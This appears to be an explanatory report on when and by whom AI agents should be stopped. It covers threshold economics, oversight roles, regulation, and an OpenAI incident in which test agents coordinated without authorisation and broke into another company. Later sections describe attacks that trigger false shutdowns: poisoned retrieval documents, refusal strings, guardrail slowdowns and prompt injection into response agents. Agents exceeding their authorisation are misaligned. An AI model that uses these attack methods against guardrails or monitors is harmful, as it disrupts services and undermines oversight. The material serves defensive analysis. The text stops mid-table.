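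Speed mattered more on 19 July, when agents read 956 secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. An automatic stop might have prevented that, but the alert concerned the package service, and responders still had to work out that a test had triggered it. Software acting on the alert alone could have cut off the package service, but it would have needed more information to stop the right agents.

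Because software places the hold automatically, the insurer's claims agent can make only about 22 calls before the hold takes effect. If the hold had to wait until an analyst finished assessing the evidence at 16 minutes, the agent could make 480.

The second premise is much weaker. In the earlier example, even software that stopped the agent only when two independent detectors raised an alert would be wrong about half the time. Computer Weekly quotes a critic of the kill-switch bill in the US House of Representatives who calls detection "the real bottleneck" and complains that nobody has defined who decides, how fast, or what happens after a false alarm shuts down something critical.

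Accuracy is less of a problem when a rule checks a plain fact. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) describes software that finds the agents running inside a company and shuts down those its security team has not approved. This rule checks agents against a list, which doesn't require inferring their intent, though it can still be wrong if the list is out of date. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research network, and an alert from one of these, such as when someone uses a decoy credential, should also need little interpretation.

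The third premise depends on how much the software stops. If each of the 88 alerts a year in the earlier example led to a 17-minute hold, the insurer's emails and refunds would be delayed for a total of about 25 hours a year. If each alert led to a two-day shutdown instead, the agent would be off for 176 days a year.

Even a short stop can do lasting harm. Senator Rand Paul, who opposed a kill-switch requirement in September 2026, asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses drug prescriptions. If a false alarm switched off that software for ten minutes, staff could easily turn it back on, but they could not undo a dangerous prescription that a pharmacist had filled in the meantime. The hospital would have to hold prescriptions or have a person check them until the software was back on.

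The three premises therefore support automatic holds on actions that can wait, such as refunds, but an automatic full stop only where the trigger is a clear fact and someone can take over the work immediately.

### How CrowdStrike and Check Point divide the decision

CrowdStrike and Okta both allow only administrators to use their kill switches, and CrowdStrike (2026) advertises its product as working "with a human in control". A person can check whether a storm explains the claims agent's behaviour before stopping it, but the agent keeps running if the only authorised person is asleep.

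With CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian, the security team decides in advance which agents may run and the software enforces that decision, so some stops need no decision during an incident. The insurer could do the same. Its claims manager could agree in January that software may hold refunds after certain alerts, so nobody would need to ask again at 10:05 on the morning of an attack.

Check Point would have software stop hijacked agents automatically and steer overzealous ones. This gives software the most power in the most dangerous cases, but it works only if the software can recognise a hijack.

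The OpenAI incident is hard to handle under this division. ETN's report on Check Point's position cites it as a well-known example of overzealous agents, because no outsider was directing them. If so, Check Point's rule would have called for steering the agents while they broke into another company. Hugging Face could see only an intruder and had every reason to want them stopped. A rule based on what the agent is doing would work better here. Any agent that entered a system without permission would lose its access, whoever or whatever directed it.

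### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The most severe alerts from OpenAI's monitoring, such as the crossing of a critical security boundary, now page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment immediately. If the safety, security and research teams cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whether or not an attacker is involved.

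On 27 June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it, so the burden of proof would have been on anyone who wanted to stop it. The new rule puts that burden on anyone who wants a test to continue, and the test stops if the evidence is still unclear after half an hour.

The standard is also very strict. If an investigation reduced the chance of a real incident to 3%, an organisation using the threshold formula would still compare that chance with the cost of a pause. Under OpenAI's rule it would not make the comparison, because a 3% chance is not conclusive proof of a false alarm. The rule in effect sets the threshold close to zero for severe alerts.

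Suppose a company receives 100 severe alerts in a year, of which two are true. Within 30 minutes, staff can prove that 70 of the 98 false alerts are false. They pause the activities behind the remaining 30 alerts, including the two true ones. At $5,000 a pause, the total cost is $150,000, so the rule pays for itself if a pause during a real incident prevents more than $75,000 of loss on average. If better records let staff clear 90 of the false alerts in time, they would make only ten pauses, and the break-even figure would fall to $25,000. Logs that can quickly show an agent was behaving normally are therefore very valuable to a company that adopts the rule.

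This rule makes sense for OpenAI's tests, because a paused test mostly inconveniences researchers, while an uncontained one can harm other companies. It would be a poor rule for an agent that dispatches ambulances, because a pause could delay emergency care.

The phrase "false positive" is ambiguous. The port sweep of 27 June really happened, so the alert was correct, but a responder could still have argued that it was a false positive because the sweep came from an approved test of hacking ability. To prevent this, the rule would need to require proof that someone had authorised the specific activity. Staff would then have had to pause the test, because its approval did not cover the message board.

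Thirty minutes is also a long time compared with the July attack, in which the agents took 29 minutes on 11 July to go from uploading their file to sharing the stolen credentials. OpenAI separately aims for its monitoring to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, so an hour could pass before a pause if both periods ran in full. The rule would probably have helped in July only because, by OpenAI's estimate, its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in.

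The remaining weakness is that the people paged may not answer. In August 2026, OpenAI was working on software that would end an evaluation if the people it paged did not answer "within a short period of time", but the company did not say how long. The software would then make the final decision only when no human did. The insurer's playbook gives software less power, since an unanswered call only prolongs the hold.

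OpenAI was also developing a tool that could halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task. Such a tool might have shortened the response on 19 July, but who may use it matters more because it can halt evaluations company-wide.

### Who decides inside the organisation

The Coalition for Secure AI's response framework gives an example of how to divide responsibility during an AI incident among four roles. The accountable person makes the decision and answers for it, and the responsible person does the work. Those consulted give advice beforehand, and those informed only need to be told.

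| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate the technical cause | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate with outsiders | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
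| Write the review afterwards | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

The incident commander, who leads the response, is accountable for taking the model offline, and the AI engineer carries out the shutdown. This keeps the decision with one person, and the engineer does not have to decide alone whether to shut down a system that colleagues may have spent months building.

The commander still depends on the engineer, who leads the technical investigation, for the facts. If the engineer wrongly concludes that the agent is harmless, the commander may have no other source of advice. An analyst from the SOC could give a second opinion, but the table has no column for the SOC. It also leaves out the business owner (the manager whose department uses the agent) and the supplier. The Coalition tells organisations to adapt the example to their own needs.

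According to the table, the commander should consult legal staff before taking the model offline, which could cause delay because they may be hard to reach at night. The insurer could ask its lawyers to approve the playbook in advance and call them during an incident only about questions the playbook doesn't cover.

Each of the other candidates has part of the knowledge that the decision needs. SOC analysts see the alert first and may be on duty all night, but they may not know what a day without the claims agent costs. The claims manager knows the cost but can't judge the evidence of an attack, and has a reason to keep the agent running because the department will have to do its work. The AI team understands the agent best, but may have nobody on call. An authority table for the insurer could draw on all of them:

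| Decision | Who may make it | Part played by the claims manager |
|---|---|---|
| Hold emails and refunds | Software, or any analyst on duty | Approves the rule in advance |
| Stop the claims agent | Incident commander, or the analyst if the commander does not answer within five minutes | Gives the cost in advance; cannot block the order |
| Cut off the rented model for every department | Incident commander | Gives advice, as do the managers of the other departments |
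| Restart the agent | Incident commander and claims manager together | Must agree |

The table makes it easier to stop the agent than to restart it. One analyst can end an attack at night, but a manager tired of processing claims by hand can't bring the agent back alone. The insurer must also protect analysts who follow the rule and turn out to be wrong, because an analyst who expects to be blamed for every false alarm will wait for more evidence even when the table allows a stop.

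OpenAI had apparently not settled these questions before July. The company promised to define who can pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify other affected parties and approve a restart. It was also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. If that behaviour had been on such a list in May, the team that noticed the message board would have had to report it. OpenAI explained that agents' misbehaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. When each team thinks a problem belongs to another, nobody may feel entitled to stop the agent.

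### When the supplier can also stop the agent

IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut down AI that is part of software a company buys. In practice, both often can. The insurer can block its own connection to a rented model, and the provider can suspend the insurer's account or withdraw the model from all customers.

A provider may see the same attack on fifty customers and recognise a pattern that each customer would miss, but it probably doesn't know which of them could manage without the model for a day. In the Drift breach, Cloudflare disabled Drift for itself three days before Salesforce cut the connection for every customer.

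Neither side should need the other's permission to stop. The insurer's contract can instead specify whom the provider will call, how much warning it will give when it can, which logs it will keep, and what it must show before the insurer reconnects. The contract should also allow the insurer to ask for an urgent stop, because only the provider can act on some problems, such as an attacker sending requests directly to the model with a stolen key for the insurer's account. The claims desk needs a manual process even if its own agent is never attacked, because the provider may stop the model for reasons unrelated to the insurer.

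### The EU AI Act and NIST's framework

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives both suppliers and users duties to stop high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. An agent that makes payments, for example, would have to stop without leaving a payment half finished.

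Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

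These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The Act does not name a security breach as a reason to suspend use, so a breach would count only if it created one of the risks in Article 26. Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use or behaviour, but it does not require a shutdown when an attempt succeeds. The insurer's agent may not be covered in any case, because it handles storm damage claims, and the only insurance uses on the Act's list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

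NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, calls for organisations to have ways to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. It also calls for them to assign responsibility for doing so, but lets each organisation choose who holds it. A claims agent that follows instructions in an attacker's email is clearly acting inconsistently with its intended use. An agent whose credentials have been copied by a thief may not be, because the agent itself still works as intended.

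### The US AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, would let the US government switch off a company's model. Neither the EU duties nor NIST's guidance would give it that power. The bill would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

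Those companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The bill also tells the Department of Homeland Security to consider requiring smaller steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving work to an earlier version. The department would have to consider whether any such step could disrupt critical infrastructure.

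The department could order a stop only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system acts in a way its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown controls;
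- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The bill's list of covered incidents does not include a security breach by itself. The theft of a model's weights would not be covered, although a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights would be. The fourth item could be broader than its name suggests. Read literally, it includes an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions, because the agent is pursuing a goal that its operator did not intend. But the bill's examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions, suggest that the sponsors had something more serious in mind than an agent tricked into issuing one refund. The department or a court would have to settle how far the definition extends.

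The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an event identical to the Hugging Face break-in would not appear to trigger the emergency power, although the sponsors cited that incident in support of their bill. The exclusion might apply even after the agents escaped, because the bill requires a controlled environment for red-teaming but not for "other structured testing". The exclusion presumably protects companies that deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, but it could do that equally well if it covered only events that stay inside the test.

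The emergency power would also be a poor substitute for a company's own decision, because a company would have up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and the July agents did their damage in about two and a half days. Once issued, the department's order would take effect quickly. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, confirm that it had complied, and tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

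The insurer would be well below the revenue limit, so the department could not order it to stop its claims agent. The department could order the model's provider to stop, and the insurer might learn of that order from the provider's notice.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* reported on 26 November 2026 that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu hoped to pass it before the current Congress ended in early January. He had a Republican co-sponsor, and another Republican, Representative Brett Guthrie, also backed a requirement for kill switches at an event in October, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

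### Other American proposals

In the Senate, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require developers of advanced AI to build in a kill switch, but the companies would decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass the bill by a fast route that required every senator's agreement. Paul objected, which blocked that route but did not defeat the bill. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul proposed a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Kennedy described the danger as a model that people can no longer control, perhaps because it has learned to improve itself, and did not mention security breaches.

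The Frontier Act, introduced in the House in July, would give a similar power to the secretary of commerce. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A breach could create such a risk, but most breaches would be far less serious.

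States have gone no further than studying the idea. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the creation of an expert panel in September to draft an AI safety guide. The Indian Express reports that the panel must consider a kill switch for advanced systems that behave dangerously or unexpectedly. Oregon's governor ordered new safeguards for the AI that the state buys, which also include considering a kill switch. Neither order, as reported, requires a company to stop anything after a breach.

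Two federal proposals are closer to the daily work of a SOC. The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced on 9 September, would ask NIST to develop ways to find, track and control AI agents. The AI INSIGHT Act, introduced by House Republicans in November, covers agents on the networks of civilian federal agencies. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* quotes the bill's sponsor, Matt Van Epps, calling each agent "a new potential target for adversaries". The bill would let agencies see which agents they have, limit each one's access, monitor what it does and shut it off if necessary. As described, it does not specify which findings would make a shutdown necessary or who in the agency would decide.

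## Attackers who set off a shutdown on purpose

Once the insurer has a rule for stopping its claims agent, anyone who can produce the right alerts can stop the agent. An induced shutdown is one that an attacker causes by setting off the trigger on purpose. The attacker may want to hurt a competitor, demand a ransom or keep the security team busy during a theft elsewhere. Taking over the stop control itself is a separate problem, because it requires no alert.

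An ordinary false stop, like the one a storm could cause at the insurer, is an accident. Anthropic warns customers that its safeguards may also block security work it permits. In an induced shutdown, an attacker chooses when the error happens, how often, and which system it affects. The attacker can trigger one the morning after a storm, when customers most need the agent, and again the next day.

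The alert may be partly correct. An email with hidden instructions is an attack on the agent, so a detector that flags the email is working as intended. But if the sender only wants the agent switched off, shutting it down does more damage than the email would have.

### Lockouts, forged addresses and alert floods

Many login systems lock an account after several wrong passwords to stop repeated guessing. Anyone who knows an employee's login name can therefore lock that employee out by typing wrong passwords, and repeat this whenever the lock expires.

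Some firewalls automatically block an internet address that seems to be attacking. An attacker can forge the return address on certain kinds of traffic, sending hostile-looking traffic that appears to come from a business partner so that the firewall blocks the partner. This rarely works for connections that need a reply, because the reply goes to the real owner of the address.

In an alert flood, the attacker sets off thousands of harmless alerts. The flood may not stop any system, but analysts fall behind and may miss the one alert that matters.

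Emergency services face similar attacks. *Over reliant and underprepared* (2026), a paper on first responders' technology, describes swatting, in which a false report sends armed police or a bomb squad to an address. Responders who go to a false report may have farther to travel to the next real emergency. Attackers have also flooded the US emergency number, 911, with calls so that real callers could not get through.

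### Turning a model's safeguards against its users

Models often refuse harmless requests because of superficial cues such as safety-related keywords, according to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). An attacker who can insert such cues into someone else's request may be able to make the model refuse it.

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) tested whether an attacker could set off the safeguards of the time on purpose. They assumed that the attacker could change the prompt template, perhaps through a flaw in the user's software. The template is the fixed text that this software adds to every request. They then searched automatically for short additions to the template that seemed harmless to a human reader but set off the safeguard.

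Adding about 30 characters to ordinary requests made Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, block more than 97% of them. Researchers found these characters using the filter's internal parameters, which Meta publishes. Additions found without the parameters made it block between 51% and 87% of requests, depending on where they appeared. Such additions made OpenAI's GPT-4o block fewer than 16%, and the researchers suspect that its stronger reasoning made it harder to mislead. Llama Guard 3 was more vulnerable than the first version of the filter, which the researchers take as a sign that developers had neglected wrongly blocked requests.

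Other studies attack systems that look up documents and pass them to the model along with the user's question. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) added a single "blocker" document to databases of 2.6 million and 8.8 million texts. They wrote each blocker to target one question, using automated trial and error and seeing only the system's answers. The blockers stopped six small open models from answering between 28% and 73% of the questions they had answered before, depending on the model and settings.

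A blocker for one of the smaller models took about 21 minutes to produce on two graphics processors. The same documents stopped at most 13% of answers from larger commercial models. When the researchers targeted three commercial models directly, they stopped 10% to 30% of answers, but they tried only ten questions. The attacker must also know the exact question in advance and keep editing the document.

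At the insurer, a repair firm with a bad record could use such a document to stop the agent from answering questions about the firm. Staff might never investigate, because models often respond that they lack the information to answer. Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher safety scores were easier to block, probably because they refuse more readily, but the comparison covered only a few models.

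Most of the models in these two studies are now old, but later work has extended the attacks. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted texts containing a plainly forbidden request to make the model refuse to answer the user's harmless question. They succeeded more than 60% of the time in many settings, with at most one planted text per question. Success against GPT-4 was 79% on one set of questions but about 25% on the other two.

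These rates may not carry over to a deployed system. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) notes that most such studies use simplified retrieval. A real system may split documents into pieces and rank them a second time, which can separate or discard the planted text. The paper also presents an attack adapted to those steps, so the steps offer limited protection.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, applied the attack to agents. Many agents now have a guardrail, often a second model that checks each action before the agent takes it. The researchers planted text that made the guardrail reason at great length before deciding. Text developed on one small open model made eight others produce 13 to 63 times their usual amount of reasoning. In tests on a coding agent, some planted text also made the guardrail rate harmless actions as high-risk, when it had rated none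 of them that way before.

One planted text can also affect agents that never read it. In a test where several agents shared a guardrail, one check took more than 12 minutes, and the other agents waited about two minutes for theirs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a more capable guardrail may reason even longer, but their results are mixed. One planted text slowed GPT-4o-mini 28-fold but a reasoning model only sevenfold.

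### Cases outside the laboratory

For a time, attackers could stop Anthropic's Claude models with a fixed string of characters that Anthropic itself had published. The string was meant for developers, who could send it to Claude to test how their software handled a refusal, but it also worked when it arrived in an email, a retrieved document or a log. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, reports that Anthropic had patched this behaviour as of May 2026.

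Olejnik, a security researcher, warned that the string could also hide an attack. If an automated software review used Claude, the string in a code comment could end the review before the security checks. Frichette lists a piece of malware that used the technique. Its makers presumably wanted to stop analysts from using Claude to examine it.

*The Refusal String Attack* (tom, 2026), a blog post published under the name of an AI agent built on Claude, describes a second case, in which the string on a discussion page stopped the agent. The agent's maintainer made the software filter out the string, then cleared the agent's stored context, which still contained it from earlier runs. The account is weak evidence because it comes from the agent itself and has no independent confirmation.

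Planted text has probably stopped some deployed AI tools, at least for a session. No public case is known in which an attacker faked a breach to make a security team shut down a company's agent. Such cases could go unrecognised, because a company that finds no theft may record the shutdown as an ordinary false alarm.

### Web pages written to halt malicious agents

Website owners can use the same weakness for defence. aphyr, who runs a personal site, described putting Anthropic's test string on web pages so that Claude would end any conversation in which it read those pages.

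In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) tested this approach with text that did not depend on a reserved string. They gave agents harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data from a website, and put text meant to halt them on the second page each agent visited. Some versions ordered the agent to stop, and one cited computer crime laws. The most effective version came from an automated search for text that would lead a model to judge its own task illegitimate.

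In the best case, that version halted 98% of the runs that reached it, and the average across agents and models was 47%. These rates apply only if the agent reads the text, which it may not do on a real site. They also fell sharply when an agent had instructions to ignore such text. With one model, the share of all runs halted dropped from 71% to 31%.

The texts also stopped harmless agents. Without them, an agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 79% of 250 ordinary web tasks. It completed 22% with the version from the automated search, and less than 2% with two others. The researchers suggest placing the text only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments. On the insurer's claims page, the text might halt a thief's agent, but it would probably also halt a customer's agent trying to file a claim.

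### What an opponent does to the threshold

The insurer's threshold calculation assumed that false alarms come at a steady rate. Research on automated response makes a similar assumption. For example, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* relies on a clear difference between alerts in normal operation and alerts during attacks. An attacker can remove that difference by setting off alerts when no theft is under way.

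The insurer stops the whole agent on a double alert from its two detectors. In the earlier calculation, about 47% of these were true (89 real and 100 accidental in a million hours). Suppose an opponent learns to set off both detectors with an otherwise harmless email and sends one every week. This adds about 5,950 double alerts, and the share that are true falls to

89 / (89 + 100 + 5,950) ≈ 1.4%

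Even one fake alert every eight weeks would push the share below the 9.75% needed for a full stop. Blocking refunds would remain worthwhile until the opponent set off a double alert about every nine hours. If the opponent could set one off every hour, the alert would have no value as evidence, and the chance of a real attack would be 0.01%, the same as before any alert.

The detectors have not changed, so if the supplier tested them again on the same data, it would find the same error rates. But the insurer's false alarm rate now depends on how many emails the opponent sends, so no one can predict it from test results.

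Fakes can also be cheap. Zhou and colleagues estimate that each new version of their planted text for coding agents cost between $0.07 and $0.46 to generate, not counting the work of developing the attack. Suppose an email to the insurer costs the opponent $1 to write and send, and one in ten sets off both detectors. Each shutdown then costs $10 on average.

| What sets off the stop | What stops | Opponent's cost | Insurer's cost | Insurer's loss per dollar the opponent spends |
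|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email from anyone | The whole agent | $10 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| An email from anyone | Refunds for all customers | $10 | $500 | $50 |
| A message from a verified customer account | That customer's session | $300 | $20 | $0.07 |

In the last row, the opponent must buy a $300 policy to get an account, and the insurer closes the account after the first fake. The $20 pays an employee to handle the matter. At one a week, the fakes in the first row would cost the opponent $520 a year and the insurer about $1.04 million.

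An attacker may persist even when the ratio in the last column is low. A criminal group expecting a $100,000 ransom can afford many $300 policies. But it would gain little from a shutdown that suspended only its own accounts, so limiting what a shutdown disables matters at least as much as making a breach more expensive to fake.

### Muting the trigger or losing the service

After the third fake in three weeks, the claims manager will probably ask the security team to mute the trigger. If they refuse, the opponent can keep shutting down the agent for $10 each time, but muting it means that a real attack that produces the same alerts won't trigger a shutdown.

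Muting would cost less than obeying every alert only if real attacks stayed below about 1.5 a year. At the insurer's usual rate of about 0.9 a year, muting would give up about $620,000 a year in prevented losses, compared with $1.04 million a year for stops caused by fakes. But that rate may not hold, because an opponent who notices that the agent no longer stops has a good reason to attack in earnest.

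*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) cites the breach of the US retailer Target, whose monitoring system correctly reported the intrusion. The security team disregarded the warnings, possibly because it had seen so many false ones, and the attackers had three weeks to copy 40 million card records. The paper does not suggest that anyone had set off false alarms on purpose, but an opponent could do so to prepare for a theft.

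In a fictional scenario in the same paper, an AI assistant persuades an analyst to mute a group of alerts, and the new rule also hides unauthorised attempts to obtain login tokens for service accounts. The insurer can reduce this risk by muting only one known text or sender, for a fixed number of days, and by requiring a second person to approve the rule.

The same choice can arise on every action when checks are automatic. In another test by Zhou and colleagues, a guardrail checked each step a shopping agent took on a website the researchers had built. Hidden text on the site raised the average time per check from about 1.3 seconds to 35. The researchers then set a 30-second limit and compared two settings for what happened when time ran out.

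When late checks let the action proceed, the agent completed six of ten tasks, but one of the six was a purchase during which ten checks timed out. When late checks blocked the action, the agent lost 34 of its 55 actions and completed only three tasks, compared with five without the attack. Ten tasks are too few for reliable rates, but they show that an attacker can gain under either setting.

Blocking only refunds after each weekly fake would be better for the insurer than muting the trigger or stopping the whole agent. It would cost about $26,000 a year and still prevent about $470,000 in losses at the usual rate of attack. An attacker can respond by sending fakes more often, so the insurer also needs to make them harder to produce and less damaging.

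### Remedies and what they cost

A trigger is harder to abuse if it requires evidence that an outsider can't easily produce. Anyone can email the claims address, but a decoy credential inside the company's systems sets off an alert only if someone has found it. The insurer could also require evidence that the agent has acted on the suspicious text. If an attacker can make the agent obey hidden instructions, the insurer has a good reason to shut it down.

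The drawback is that data may leave before that evidence appears. Starting the playbook's short hold as soon as a suspicious text arrives would reduce this risk.

Stopping only one customer's session also limits the damage. But the insurer must tie the stop to a verified login. Otherwise, an attacker could get a customer blocked by forging their email address, much as attackers can abuse account lockouts. This approach fails if the planted text is in a document that every session reads, because the system would suspend one customer after another. The team would need to quarantine the document instead. The guardrail should have separate capacity for different groups of sessions, so that one slow check cannot hold up all the others.

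The insurer could limit how often one trigger can stop the whole agent. For example, after two full stops in a month, further alerts of the same kind would lead only to a hold and a call to an analyst. This would cap the cost of automatic full stops at $40,000 a month. An attacker might use up both stops and then begin a real theft, so the analyst must still be able to order a third full stop.

Filters can remove some planted text, but they also have drawbacks. Shafran and colleagues' blocker documents read like gibberish, and a test for unnatural wording separated them well from ordinary documents. The text used by Zhou and colleagues was fluent, and a standard prompt-injection filter rated it almost certainly harmless.

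Rewording each question before looking up documents cut the success rate of Shafran and colleagues' attack to 16% or less. It also made the system fail to answer 5% to 14% of the reworded questions, depending on the model, even though it had answered the originals. The system answered some other questions only after they were reworded. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, two defences still let at least 40% of attacks succeed, while the filter caught fewer than 30% of the harmful requests it was meant to block.

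A fast restart makes each shutdown less useful to the opponent. The slowest step may be finding the planted text, and *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) proposes a way to trace poisoned passages in retrieved documents down to individual characters. But a team that has seen several fake alerts may assume the next one is also fake and restart the agent with a real attacker's instructions still in memory. So the insurer should keep its usual restart checks and save time by automating them.

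A fallback can replace the stopped service. When safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model flag a request as work on developing advanced AI, the request goes to another model, Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. Fortune (2026) reports that users can see when this happens.

A second model might be a poor fallback for the insurer, because it could read the same email and fail in the same way. A web form with fixed fields, backed by staff who can approve claims, would be harder to disrupt by email. The insurer would have to keep the form working and the staff trained even in months when nothing goes wrong. If this reduced the cost of a full stop from $20,000 to $3,000, the threshold for a full stop would fall from 9.75% to 1.25%. The insurer could then afford to stop the agent on every double alert, even if an opponent sent one fake a week.

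## Attackers who exploit the stop controls or the outage

An attacker can also disable the insurer's claims agent without faking an alert, by logging in to the console staff use to stop agents. With that access, the attacker could switch off every agent the company runs, or change the settings so that a real stop order has no effect. A fraudster may not need the console, because whenever the agent goes down, the process that replaces it may check refunds less carefully.

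### Triton and the CrowdStrike outage

In 2017 attackers broke into the emergency shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Such a system monitors an industrial process and shuts it down if conditions become dangerous. According to findings by the security firm FireEye, summarised in CircleID (2017), the attackers gained remote access to the workstation that engineers use to program the safety controllers, then used malware called Triton to reprogram them.

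Some of the controllers entered a fail-safe state, which shut down the plant's process and led the owner to investigate. Security Affairs reports that FireEye judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was developing a way to cause physical damage and had caused the shutdown by mistake. The FBI warned in 2022 that Triton can make safety systems stop working or work unsafely, according to Dark Reading's *Triton Malware Still Targeting Energy Firms* (2022).

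For the insurer, the equivalent of that workstation is any computer or account that can change the gateway's rules. Triton also shows why it matters how a control fails, because the controllers' fail-safe state stopped the plant and exposed the attack. A gateway that failed closed after clumsy tampering would likewise stop the claims agent and draw attention. If the gateway failed open, the agent would keep running, and staff might discover the damage only when they next tried to stop the agent.

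The comparison is weaker on the difficulty of the attack. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by another security firm, describes the malware as highly targeted and unlikely to be an immediate threat even to the manufacturer's other customers. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team for EU institutions, reports that the same attacker allegedly spent almost a year in a second site's network before reaching the safety workstation. By contrast, the stop control for an AI agent may be an ordinary web page that an attacker could misuse with one stolen administrator login. The harm would usually be smaller too, since an attack on a claims agent, for example, can't cause an explosion.

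The second precedent was an accident. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon security software. According to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*, Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system. The fault therefore crashed whole computers, many of which then restarted and crashed again in a loop. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

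CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

An attacker who took over a supplier's update or command channel could reach just as many customers at once. An agent that receives a false stop order should be easier to restore than a computer that can't start, because the machine under it still works. But an attacker could change administrators' passwords and repeat the order, whereas CrowdStrike was trying to undo its own mistake. CrowdStrike now sells a kill switch for AI agents. Before buying any such product, the insurer should ask who at the supplier can send commands to it, and whether the insurer can try each update on a few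 machines first.

### Response agents that can disable other systems

Some SOCs let an AI agent carry out part of the response, such as isolating a machine or revoking an account. The agent reads logs, and an attacker can plant text in them, for example through the browser name sent with a web request. That text could lead the agent to shut down a healthy system or leave the attacker's machine alone.

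*Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington's paper for a 2026 workshop at the NDSS security conference, proposes a software layer called Agent-Lock to limit this. Addington assumes that the attacker is already inside the network and can plant text in logs and give a machine a misleading name, but cannot change the response agent's model, Agent-Lock's code or the company's list of systems. Agent-Lock is also meant to catch mistakes that no attacker caused, such as when an agent mistakes a busy login server for one that is mining cryptocurrency and shuts it down.

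The response agent has to submit each action on a fixed form that names the target, the evidence and its source, and a way to undo the action. A rule engine, which contains no language model, then allows the action, blocks it or passes it to a person.

| Rule | What it would mean at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Block disruptive actions against the most critical systems, and against any system missing from the list | The response agent cannot shut down the login server |
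| Require evidence from a trusted source for high-impact actions | Text in a customer's email cannot justify stopping the claims agent |
| Limit disruptive actions per system or account in a given period | The response agent cannot stop and restart the claims agent all day |
| Keep monitoring and login systems reachable | The response agent cannot cut off the SIEM |
| Pass the decision to a person after more than three medium-risk actions within a minute | A rapid series of small stops needs approval |

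Addington tested a GPT-4 response agent on 50 invented incidents, running each one five times. Twenty simulated real threats, 15 simulated harmless or low-risk events, ten contained planted instructions, and five contained forged logs that blamed the company's own systems.

| Result | No safeguard | Fixed form only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
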